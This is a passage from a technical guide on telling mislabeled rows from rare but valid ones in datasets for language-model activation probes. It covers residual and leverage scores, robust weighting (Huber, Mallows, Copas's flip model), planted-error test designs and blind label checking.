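These results measure how well each score separates one kind of planted example from ordinary ones, but not how well it separates the kinds from each other. A score that ranked all mislabeled and atypical images above all ordinary images would do perfectly in both tests, but it could be useless for telling mislabeled images from atypical ones. Seedat and colleagues acknowledge that the scores can't be used to identify which kind of hardness a dataset contains.

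Another of their experiments suggests why. When they magnified images tenfold instead of twofold, or made other alterations more severe, every score indicated that the images were harder. Scores based on loss or its gradient changed the most. Loss and residuals rank examples in the same order, so a large residual can partly reflect how unusual the input is, even when the label is correct.

### Newer tests from 2025 and 2026

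Later work has improved the detection of wrong labels but has added less evidence about rare examples. *LiNC* (Moturu, Taati and Goldenberg, 2026) uses a setup closer to a probe than those above, because it trains only the last block and final classifier of an image model and keeps the rest frozen. On a set of medical images with 20 percent random wrong labels, AUM detected the wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.603 for counting how often the network forgot an image during ordinary training.

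Moturu and colleagues' own score reached an AUROC of 0.984. It gives each image a trust value, which rises during training if the loss on the recorded label is lower than the *entropy* of the prediction, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the labels. With two labels, this happens exactly when the recorded label has a probability above 0.5, so for a finished probe, whether trust rises or falls would add no information beyond the residual. The paper also sorts the trust values into clean, ambiguous and noisy groups, but the AUROC measures only how well the values identify randomly flipped labels, not whether rare valid images are kept out of the noisy group.

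*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares a harmless mole mislabeled as melanoma with a correctly labeled one that is hard to classify, and finds that entropy alone can't reliably separate such cases. Throughout training, predictions for mislabeled images mostly disagreed with their labels, while predictions for hard valid images sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed.

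*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses examples from minority classes as a stand-in for hard valid ones. Detectors with uncalibrated probabilities tended to rate these examples as untrustworthy, while calibrated detectors did not. This should be relevant to probes too, because Platt scaling can shift every logit by a constant, which makes one label more probable. That shift can stop the rare class from filling the top of the review list, but it can't do this for a rare format within a class, because it is the same for every row.

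*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) studies examples used to train language models to behave as people want. The researchers ranked the examples by loss on held-out data and flipped the labels of the hardest 40 percent. This did not fix the drop in performance that those examples caused, so label errors were probably not the main cause. A smaller number of the labels could still have been wrong, because flipping all of them would also have made the correct ones wrong.

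### Why random flips are easier to find than systematic errors

Most of these experiments planted random errors, which are the easiest kind to detect. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that randomly mislabeled examples differ from one another, so each influences its own fit more than any other example does. Other examples support a wrong label only when the errors follow a pattern.

Pleiss and colleagues tested their method on data where wrong labels were always the next class in a fixed order. If 40 percent of birds are labeled "dog," the network learns to give every bird a probability of about 60 percent for "bird" and 40 percent for "dog." This lowers the margins of correctly labeled birds and raises those of mislabeled ones, so the two groups overlap. The method still worked well when 20 percent of labels were wrong, but recall fell at 30 and 40 percent. On CIFAR-10 with 40 percent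 of labels wrong, test error after removing the flagged images was 41.3 percent, compared with 12.5 percent when the errors were random.

The effect on a probe depends on how many labels are wrong within a group the probe can distinguish. Suppose every row in a group has the same correct label, and the probe's held-out probabilities match the group's recorded labels.

| Share of the group with wrong labels | Pearson residual of a wrong label | Pearson residual of a correct label |
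|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9.9 | 0.10 |
| 10 percent | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 40 percent | 1.2 | 0.82 |
| 75 percent | 0.58 | 1.7 |

Fifteen errors spread at random over 1,500 rows would be only 1 percent of the labels, and each would stand out. Fifteen errors among twenty negated statements, as in the earlier masking example, correspond to the last row of the table. The CoLA audit found signs of this problem in real data, where an ordinary probe reproduced many disputed labels on sentences it had not trained on.

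A high rate of random label errors also obscures the correct label more when there are only two labels. If 40 percent of the labels in a ten-class dataset are wrong at random, each wrong class receives only about 4 percent, so the correct label remains by far the most common. With two labels, all 40 percent fall on the same wrong one. Good results on many-class datasets with random errors may therefore overstate how well the same methods would work on two-label probe datasets.

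### What carries over to a probe

AUM and forgetting time depend on how a network changes during training, and a probe has no comparable history. Its activations are frozen, and with an L2 penalty its weights end at the same best fit wherever they start. The steps to that fit depend on the fitting software, so a margin averaged over them would partly measure the software's settings.

Maini and colleagues analyzed a similar case mathematically, using a linear model with more coordinates than examples and no penalty. The first half of the data contains one mislabeled example and one rare example, and the second half contains neither. The mislabeled example shares its main features with many examples in the second half, so further training on that half pushes its prediction towards the correct label. The rare example's features are at right angles to those of the other examples, so its prediction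 only drifts.

After a suitable amount of training, the model therefore predicts the correct label for the mislabeled example and still fits the rare one. With unlimited training it forgets both, because it approaches the fit it would have reached from the second half alone. A fully fitted probe is like this second case, so the order of forgetting can't distinguish mislabeled examples from rare ones.

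The final predictions still differ, because the model predicts the opposite of the wrong label but has only about an even chance of predicting the rare example's label. Held-out residuals show the same difference. In the earlier example, they were 7.4 for a wrong label and 1.0 for an unrelated activation. Leaving a row out can therefore separate the two cases if the rare row is unrelated to the others. It wouldn't help with the Japan statement, whose activation shares features with affirmative statements that have the opposite label.

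The distance that Forouzesh and Thiran used is less likely to work for probes. They observed that as a network trains, it brings the representations of hard images closer together, but not necessarily those of mislabeled images. Training a probe doesn't change the frozen activations, so the Icelandic sentence would remain far from the average true statement even if the probe classified it correctly.

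A researcher can get the equivalent of threshold samples by calculating what each row's residual would be with the other label, without adding an extra class or refitting. A row's held-out logit doesn't depend on its own label, so flipping the label changes the size of its Pearson residual to the reciprocal. For example, a residual of 0.14 becomes about 7.

So a probe's accuracy also largely determines how well it finds random flips. Suppose the held-out logits, signed so that positive values favor the correct label, follow a normal distribution, and the flips are too few to change the fit. A probe with 95 percent held-out accuracy would then find the flips with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC would be 0.965 at 90 percent accuracy and 0.77 at 70 percent. A high AUROC on random flips therefore mostly confirms that the probe is accurate on ordinary rows, and doesn't show that it can tell those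 flips from rare valid rows.

### A planted-error test for language-model probes

None of these experiments tested whether residual and leverage together can separate wrong labels from rare valid examples in a language-model probe's dataset. Two studies came close but addressed other questions. Dorseuil and colleagues applied a score that combines both measures to a BERT probe, but used it to estimate privacy risk. Kantamneni and colleagues found doubtful labels in CoLA by looking at where a probe's predictions differed from them, but did not measure how unusual the activations were.

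*Cities* would be a good dataset for a direct test, because its labels are easy to check and Marks and Tegmark built a matching set of negated statements. A researcher could plant five kinds of row, one kind at a time and then in combination:

1. **Random errors:** flip the labels of 15 ordinary statements.
2. **Systematic errors:** add 20 negated statements and flip the labels of 15.
3. **Rare valid rows:** add correctly labeled negated statements, or ordinary statements translated into Spanish, in groups of 1, 5 and 20.
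4. **Rare rows with wrong labels:** add the same statements with their labels flipped.
5. **Faulty activations:** replace the activations of 15 statements with those from the token before the final period.

The researcher would then compute a held-out residual and a distance for every row, keeping all statements about the same city in one fold. The main comparison would be between random errors and rare valid rows, without the ordinary rows, which inflate most published scores. The researcher would rank the rows by residual alone, by distance alone, and by a simple classifier that uses both. The researcher should train that classifier and choose any cut-offs on *cities*, then test them on a different collection, such as the comparisons of numbers, so that the rules aren't fitted to the answers used to test them.

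Two further figures would measure the practical effect of mistakes. The first is the share of all wrong labels that fall among the 30 rows a reviewer has time to read. The second is the share of rare valid rows that would remain if someone deleted those 30 rows without reading them. Choosing 30 rows at random gives the baseline for each.

One planting is too few, because the 15 errors could by chance fall on unusually easy statements. A hundred plantings of each of the five kinds, with ten fits each, would take 5,000 fits. At about a second per fit, one layer and one group size would take roughly an hour and a half. The language model would have to process each text only once.

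The result for lone negated statements would be the most informative. Their residuals should be large when the labels are correct and small when the labels are wrong, so no combination of residual and distance could establish which labels are right. A large distance could still separate these statements from random errors in ordinary rows, but if residual alone separated them equally well, there would be little reason to compute a distance. Repeating the test with groups of 5 and 20 negated statements would show how many similar rows the probe needs before the correctly labeled ones stop looking like errors.

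Both measures would look better on random label flips than on real mistakes, so a second stage should use plausible mistakes. In *cities*, these could be wrong labels on statements about places that share a name. In the honest–deceptive instruction pairs, a realistic mistake would be to swap the labels on the two versions of a fact.

A final stage could look for natural errors in an existing deception dataset. Reviewers would check the rows with the largest residuals or distances and a random sample of the remaining rows, without knowing why each row was selected. The random sample is needed to estimate how many wrong labels both measures miss.

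## Which repair suits which kind of row

The right repair for a suspicious row depends on what the researcher finds when checking it. The researcher should correct a wrong label and re-extract a vector taken from the wrong token, but a rare prompt with a correct label needs no repair.

| What the check finds | Repair | Harm from a wrong repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary activation, wrong label | Correct the label | Deleting the row loses a usable example |
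| Ordinary activation, correct label | Keep the row | Flipping the label creates a new error |
| No single correct label | Reword or remove the text | Either label is arbitrary |
| Unusual activation, faulty extraction | Extract it again | Relabeling leaves the faulty vector in place |
| Unusual activation, sound extraction, correct label | Keep the row and collect more like it | Deleting it narrows what the probe covers |
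| Bad leverage point, label and activation both correct | Keep the row and collect more like it | A low weight hides a failure of the probe |

### Checking labels blind

For a vertical outlier, the best first step is *blind re-adjudication*, in which a reviewer labels the row again without seeing the recorded label or the probe's prediction, since either could sway a borderline decision. The reviewer needs the text, a definition of the target, and the relevant evidence, such as a reference work, the original instruction or the full transcript. The review list should also include randomly chosen rows, so that the reviewer can't assume every row is suspect.

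A single extra judgment may not be enough. Quinino (2019) shows that statistical corrections for misrecorded 0/1 outcomes can lead to serious errors when each case has only one evaluation, and proposes using several independent evaluations or their majority. Disagreement between two reviewers also gives an estimate of their error rate. If each errs independently at rate γ, they disagree on 2γ(1 − γ) of the rows, so 2 percent disagreement implies an error rate of about 1 percent. The true rate could be higher, because disagreement doesn't reveal mistakes that both reviewers make.

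If the reviewers confirm the recorded label, the row should stay, however large its residual. Flipping labels without a check can add more errors than it removes. With 1 percent of labels wrong at random, about a third of the rows labeled 0 at p̂ = 0.98 are mislabeled. Flipping 100 such labels would correct 33 and make 67 correct ones wrong, doubling the number of errors. Deleting the 100 rows would remove the errors along with 67 correctly labeled exceptions. A refitted probe would then be too confident about similar texts, because its training data would no longer include those exceptions.

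### Capping large residuals

When there are too many rows to check, a researcher can instead limit how strongly each one affects the fit. An ordinary fit without a penalty solves Σ(y − p̂)x = 0. Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, multiplies each term by a weight w. *Huber weights*, named after the statistician Peter Huber, depend on the Pearson residual r:

w = min(1, c/|r|).

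Rows with residuals up to c in absolute value keep their full weight, and larger residuals count as if their absolute value were c. With c = 1.5, the mislabeled Paris row, whose residual is −7.0, gets a weight of 0.21.

These weights distort the probabilities unless the fit includes a correction. Suppose a group of rows has identical activations and correct labels, 98 percent of which are 1. An ordinary fit that is free to match the group gives it p̂ = 0.98. Huber weights with c = 1.5 reduce the influence of the rare 0s and raise p̂ to 0.999. Victoria-Feser avoids this by subtracting from each row's w(y − p̂) the average value it would have if the model were correct.

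A high-dimensional probe can also overfit a mislabeled row, making its training residual too small to lower its weight. In the earlier example of a wrong label, the training residual was only 0.14, so the row would keep its full weight. Its held-out residual was 7.4, which gives a weight of 0.20. A practical fix is to calculate the weights from held-out residuals and then refit, although Victoria-Feser's theory doesn't cover that procedure.

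*Robust and sparse logistic regression* describes a method designed to work with more inputs than rows. It combines a penalty with weights that fall smoothly as the probability of the recorded label falls. At one of its settings, the mislabeled Paris row would get a weight of 0.14. Unlike an L2-penalized probe's fit, its result can depend on where the search begins, so the software starts from four different sets of weights and keeps the best result.

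### A model in which labels flip

Copas (1988), in *Binary Regression Models for Contaminated Data*, proposed a model that allows for a small number of misrecorded labels. In its simplest form, each label flips with probability γ, so the probability of a recorded 1 is

(1 − γ)p + γ(1 − p) = γ + (1 − 2γ)p,

where p is the probability that the correct label is 1. With γ = 0.01, the probability of a recorded 1 always lies between 0.01 and 0.99. No single row can then add more than −log 0.01 = 4.6 to the total loss, however confident the probe is.

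Fitting this model is like replacing each recorded label with the probability that the correct label is 1. The table compares how strongly a recorded 0 pulls against the probe under three methods, measured by the size of the factor that multiplies x in the fitting equation. The Huber column leaves out the correction.

| Probability of a correct 1 | Ordinary fit | Huber weights, c = 1.5 | Flip model, γ = 0.01 |
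|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| 0.999 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The flip model barely changes the influence of rows whose labels moderately disagree with the probe's predictions, but it nearly removes the influence of a row labeled 0 when the probe gives label 1 a probability close to 1.

Reversing the signs of all the weights and replacing γ with 1 − γ gives exactly the same probabilities for the recorded labels. Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2023), in *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification*, treat this ambiguity as *label switching*. It disappears if we assume that fewer than half of the labels are wrong. When the two labels have different error rates, the usual terms are *sensitivity*, the chance that a true 1 is recorded as 1, and *specificity*, the chance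 that a true 0 is recorded as 0. According to software documentation on Quantargo, the two should add up to at least 1, since otherwise the labeling would be worse than chance. Separate rates suit an LLM judge that misses many lies but rarely calls an honest answer a lie.

Genuine exceptions are harder to distinguish from errors. If 98 percent of a group's labels are 1, an ordinary fit gives p = 0.98, the flip model with γ = 0.01 gives 0.99, and the flip model with γ = 0.02 gives 1, which means every 0 is treated as a mislabeled row. The labels alone aren't enough to determine which estimate is right, so γ should be estimated from a sample of independently checked rows.

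Without such a sample, a researcher can refit the probe with several values of γ, such as 0, 0.01 and 0.05, and check whether its held-out predictions change much. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Binary outcome misclassification*, notes that corrections for misrecorded outcomes can serve as a sensitivity analysis when the pattern of errors is unknown. R-bloggers' *Robust logistic regression* (2013), a repost of a blog exchange, suggests instead estimating the limits on the probabilities as part of the fit, with the lower one between 0 and 0.1. The model would still be unsuitable if a script had mislabeled fifteen of twenty negated statements, because it assumes the same error rate for all rows.

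### The dispute over bias

Copas also found that *resistant* fits, which limit the effect of outliers, produced larger coefficients than maximum likelihood, and concluded that the coefficients needed shrinking. This can happen when the rare 0s lose weight, which raises the group's logit from 3.9 to 7.0 in the Huber example above. For small samples, Copas recommended a bias-corrected version of the flip model.

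Carroll and Pederson (1993), in *On Robustness in the Logistic Regression Model*, replied that the problem was specific to the resistant fits Copas had studied. They found others, in the Mallows class, whose weights depend on the inputs and whose bias was often about the same as ordinary logistic regression's, and sometimes smaller. They also showed that Copas's corrected estimate is inconsistent, meaning that it doesn't approach the true coefficients even with unlimited data from an ordinary logistic model. Their modified version of his estimate is consistent and belongs to the Mallows class.

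The reply addresses a general objection to robust fitting, but not the problem with uncorrected residual weights. How much that problem matters depends on how the researcher uses the probe. If the probe's coefficients are all too large by the same factor, its accuracy and AUROC may not change, but it will be overconfident, so a second search for wrong labels would flag too many rows. Calibrating the probe on held-out rows with checked labels would reduce the overconfidence.

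### Unusual activations with plausible labels

When a row has an unusual activation, the researcher should first check the extraction by running the text through the model again and confirming the layer, token position and chat template. If the new vector is ordinary, the researcher should replace the old one with it and look for the same fault in other rows.

Some faults affect so many rows that no single row stands out. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the AI texts were more likely to end in a period and the human texts in a space. A single sparse-autoencoder latent that seemed to respond mainly to punctuation distinguished the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82. When the researchers ran an ordinary probe on about 2.8 million tokens of general text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation. Making all the texts end the same way and extracting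 every activation again would be a better repair than deleting distant rows, which would not remove this shortcut.

If the extraction is sound and the label is plausible, the row should stay, because deleting it could make the probe fail on similar inputs. In another of Kantamneni and colleagues' tests, a latent that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99 scored only 0.64 when they translated the sentences into French. This was a single latent, not a full probe, and ordinary probes generally did better on altered prompts than probes built on latents. Still, a researcher who deleted the few French rows from a mostly English dataset could cause a similar failure, and an English test set would not reveal it.

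One rare row is seldom enough to teach a probe about a whole format, so finding one is also a reason to collect more like it. A researcher who wants the probe to work in Icelandic could collect twenty Icelandic statements about different cities, then test each one on a probe fitted to the other nineteen and the English rows. Half should be true and half false, because a probe trained only on true ones could learn to treat the language as a sign of truth. Some Icelandic statements should also go into the test set.

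*Rescaling* suits an activation that is unusual only because of its length or a few enormous coordinates. A researcher could divide every vector by its length or limit every standardized coordinate to between −5 and 5. The same rule must apply to all training rows and every new text. If the researcher rescaled only the flagged rows, the probe would later receive similar activations that had not been rescaled. Rescaling can also remove useful information, so the researcher should first compare results with and without it on held-out rows.

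### Mallows weights

*Mallows weights* are named after Colin Mallows, who described the approach in 1975. They depend on the activation alone:

w = min(1, c/distance).

A row whose distance is ten times the cut-off c gets a weight of 0.1. Victoria-Feser uses a variation of the Mahalanobis distance, but a robust distance calculated on a reduced set of components would be easier to apply to a probe.

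These weights need no correction for bias. If the model is correct, the average of y − p at a given x is zero, and multiplying by a weight that depends only on x keeps it at zero. With enough data, the weighted fit therefore approaches the same answer as the ordinary one, although it gives distant rows less weight.

That argument fails if the probe's pattern is wrong for a rare format, because Mallows weights then shift the fit towards the common texts. Ten correctly labeled Icelandic rows with weights of 0.1 count as one row, which wastes much of the effort of collecting them. Mallows weights are therefore reasonable when a researcher suspects faulty activations but can't check them all. Rows that the researcher has checked and wants the probe to handle should have a weight of 1.

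### Bad leverage points

For a bad leverage point, the researcher should check both the label and the activation, starting with re-extracting the activation because that usually takes less work. If the vector changes, the researcher should recalculate the residual before judging the label, because the disagreement may have disappeared. If the vector stays the same, the researcher should have the label re-adjudicated blind. If the researcher can recover neither the evidence for the label nor the source of the activation, removing the row is defensible, provided the researcher reports it.

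The label and the activation may both be correct, as with "The city of Paris is not in Japan," labeled 1. That row had a held-out residual of 4.4 earlier, so with c = 1.5 its Huber weight would be 0.34, and a Mallows weight of 0.3 would reduce the total to 0.10. The weighted probe would then learn almost nothing from the one row that shows its pattern fails for negation. Relabeling the row 0 would be worse, because it would teach the probe the wrong pattern. The useful repair is to add more negated statements, both true and false. If the probe still fails on them, the chosen layer may not represent truth in a way that one linear probe can read for both affirmative and negated statements.

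### What the simulations tested

Victoria-Feser simulated datasets with two normally distributed inputs and 100, 50 or 25 rows. She corrupted 1 to 5 percent of the rows and compared ordinary logistic regression with three robust methods. The first used Huber weights alone, the second multiplied them by Mallows weights, and the third used a single weight based on both residual and distance. She tuned all three to be 85 percent as efficient as the ordinary fit on clean data.

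| Fault | Ordinary fit | Huber and Mallows weights combined |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | could be biased at 1 percent | withstood at least 3 percent |
| One input replaced by 10 | could be biased at 1 percent | withstood at least 3 percent |
| Both faults | could be biased at 1 percent of each | withstood at least 3 percent of each |

The combined weights did best overall. With 100 rows, one error (1 percent) could be enough to bias the ordinary fit. But under one of the two sets of true coefficients, some estimates stayed almost unbiased with every method, even with 5 percent of labels flipped. With 25 rows, all the methods were unstable even on clean data. Corruption also tended to lower the estimated standard errors, so a biased coefficient could look more certain than it was.

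Victoria-Feser replaced the input x in some rows, kept the label generated from the old x, and called these rows "leverages." Under one set of coefficients, an input of 10 raised a typical logit to about 28, which makes a label of 1 almost certain. The average probability of a 1 before the change was 0.4, so roughly 60 percent of the corrupted rows would have had a label of 0 and become bad leverage points. In the rest, the label matched the new x by chance. None of the rows was a rare but genuine input with its own correct label, so the simulation supports reducing the weight of faulty activations but not of rare valid prompts.

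The other set of coefficients already made a label of 1 more common, so only about 28 percent of the corrupted rows would have contradicted the model. This may partly explain why most coefficients were less biased in that case, a difference Victoria-Feser could not account for.

Victoria-Feser also applied the methods to 135 pregnant women's plans for feeding their babies. The coefficient for the age at which a woman left full-time education was 0.17 and not statistically significant in the ordinary fit, but 0.83 and significant with the combined weights. She prefers the weighted result but says there is no definite answer about which to trust. Without checking the influential cases, we can't tell whether the weights reduced the influence of errors or of valid but unusual cases.

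Croux and colleagues tested a simpler estimator that gives a row a weight of 0 if its robust distance exceeds a cut-off and 1 otherwise. They used it on the simulated samples described earlier, in which 11 added bad leverage points made the slopes collapse. Both true slopes were 0.141. With the outliers included, the slopes averaged about 0.02 in the ordinary fit and about 0.14 in the weighted fit. The ordinary model classified 59.4 percent of the original rows correctly, and the weighted model classified 63.5 percent correctly.

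This protection made the slope estimates less accurate when the data had no outliers. Their mean squared errors were almost twice as large for the weighted estimator (0.010 and 0.009) as for the ordinary fit (0.006 and 0.005). Distant rows are often the most informative about a slope, so discarding them probably accounts for much of the difference. Croux and colleagues say that reducing the weight of good leverage points seems unnecessary, although it can prevent numerical problems.

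The harm could be much greater in a probe dataset. In the earlier example of 700 English and 300 Spanish rows, the weighted estimator could fit only the English rows, even if all 300 Spanish labels were correct.

### How much random label noise a probe tolerates

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest test of random label errors in language-model probes, using 113 datasets with 0/1 labels. They flipped between 0 and 50 percent of the training labels, in 11 steps, and tested the probes on unflipped labels. The main experiment used activations from Gemma-2-9B and up to 1,024 training rows per dataset. It compared L2-penalized logistic regression with a probe on 128 sparse-autoencoder latents.

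The sparse probe had no average advantage at any noise level, and the researchers reached the same conclusion with Llama-3.1-8B. They had hoped interpretable latents would help a probe ignore incorrect labels. They aimed to compare methods rather than set a safe error rate, and the effect of noise differed between datasets.

With a strong penalty, all fitted probabilities are close to 0.5, so the weights are approximately X′(y − 0.5)/λ. For balanced classes, these weights point along the difference between the two classes' average activations. Random flips at rate γ multiply the expected difference by 1 − 2γ but don't change its direction, and the random variation in the averages stays about the same. The dataset is then roughly as useful as a clean one with (1 − 2γ)² times as many rows.

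| Labels flipped at random | Approximate clean equivalent of 1,000 rows |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 960 |
| 10 percent | 640 |
| 20 percent | 360 |
| 40 percent | 40 |
| 50 percent | 0 |

A 1 percent rate of random errors thus degrades the probe about as much as removing 40 of 1,000 rows, so correcting those errors may barely change its AUROC. The errors can degrade it more when the penalty is weak, because the probe can then fit individual wrong labels. The calculation doesn't apply to systematic errors, such as the fifteen mislabeled negated statements.

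Mishra and colleagues tested the far end of this range by shuffling the labels of their medical statements, which makes about half the labels wrong when the classes are balanced. The average AUROC over all layers fell to 0.488, compared with 0.710 to 0.770 for the real labels. Even with shuffled labels, the best layer for a given model and writing style scored as high as 0.622. Anyone who tries many layers should therefore run the same selection on shuffled labels before drawing much from a modest score.

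### Why pruning by residual inflates the score

Suppose a probe agrees with the recorded labels on 900 of 1,000 held-out rows. If a researcher deletes the other 100 as "mislabeled" and scores the probe on the remaining rows, its accuracy will be 100 percent, whether all of the deleted labels were wrong or none were. A probe trained on shuffled labels would also score 100 percent if its misses were deleted.

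*Robust and sparse logistic regression* contains a milder example from real data, in which the researchers predict whether cars run on petrol or diesel. They excluded from every test set the seven cars that the most robust version of the model identified as outliers. On the remaining test cars, the average error was 2.6 percent for the robust method and 9.1 percent for an ordinary penalized logistic regression. The researchers also used these test errors to choose the robust method's main setting, and both choices favor that method.

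The seven cars were of more than one kind. The Hyundai i30 was labeled petrol, but the researchers found that it seemed to be available mainly or even only with a diesel engine, so the label may have been wrong. The Mini Convertible was a diesel, which the paper calls exceptional for such a small car. Leaving it out of the test could hide a failure on a rare but valid case. Both methods were tested on the same cars, but the robust method had determined which ones were left out.

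Pruning training rows by held-out residual is less circular if the test set is untouched, but it can still reinforce a shortcut. If a probe tracks obedience instead of truth, deleting the rows where the two conflict makes obedience an even better predictor of the remaining labels. The next round of pruning is then more likely to remove any conflicting rows that survived.

### Testing repairs on independently checked labels

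An independent test set makes it possible to find out whether a repair has helped:

1. Set aside a random test set before fitting any probe, keeping all rows about the same fact or prompt together. Add extra rows in each rare format that the probe should cover, and score these separately.
2. Have two reviewers check every test label without seeing the recorded label or any probe score, and ask a third to settle disagreements. Put texts with no single correct label in a separate group instead of quietly deleting them.
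3. Find suspicious rows in the remaining data, using held-out residuals and distances. Check them blind, mixed with random rows, and record the reason for every change.
4. Fit one probe to the original training data and one to the repaired data. If the repair involved deletion, fit another after deleting the same number of random rows.
5. Choose λ and any robust weights without using the test set. Then score all the probes once on the checked labels, with a separate result for each format.

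Kantamneni and colleagues did not use validation scores to choose between methods in their label-noise experiment, because some validation labels had been flipped too. If labels are flipped at random at rate γ, a probe with true accuracy a has an expected accuracy of γ + (1 − 2γ)a against the recorded labels. At a 20 percent flip rate, two probes with true accuracies of 95 and 90 percent would score about 77 and 74 percent. With enough rows, the better probe would usually still score higher, but the gap would shrink from five points to three. If the errors followed a pattern, the probe that best reproduced them could score highest, so a small validation set with checked labels is safer.

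The test set also has to be large enough to detect the improvement. With 300 independent rows and 95 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so separate accuracy figures can't establish a gain of one point. Comparing the probes only on the rows where they disagree is more sensitive. For example, the repaired probe might be right on ten of twelve such rows. If the probes were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 percent of the time. A test set with only three Icelandic statements could not support a similar conclusion about Icelandic, no matter how many English rows it contained.
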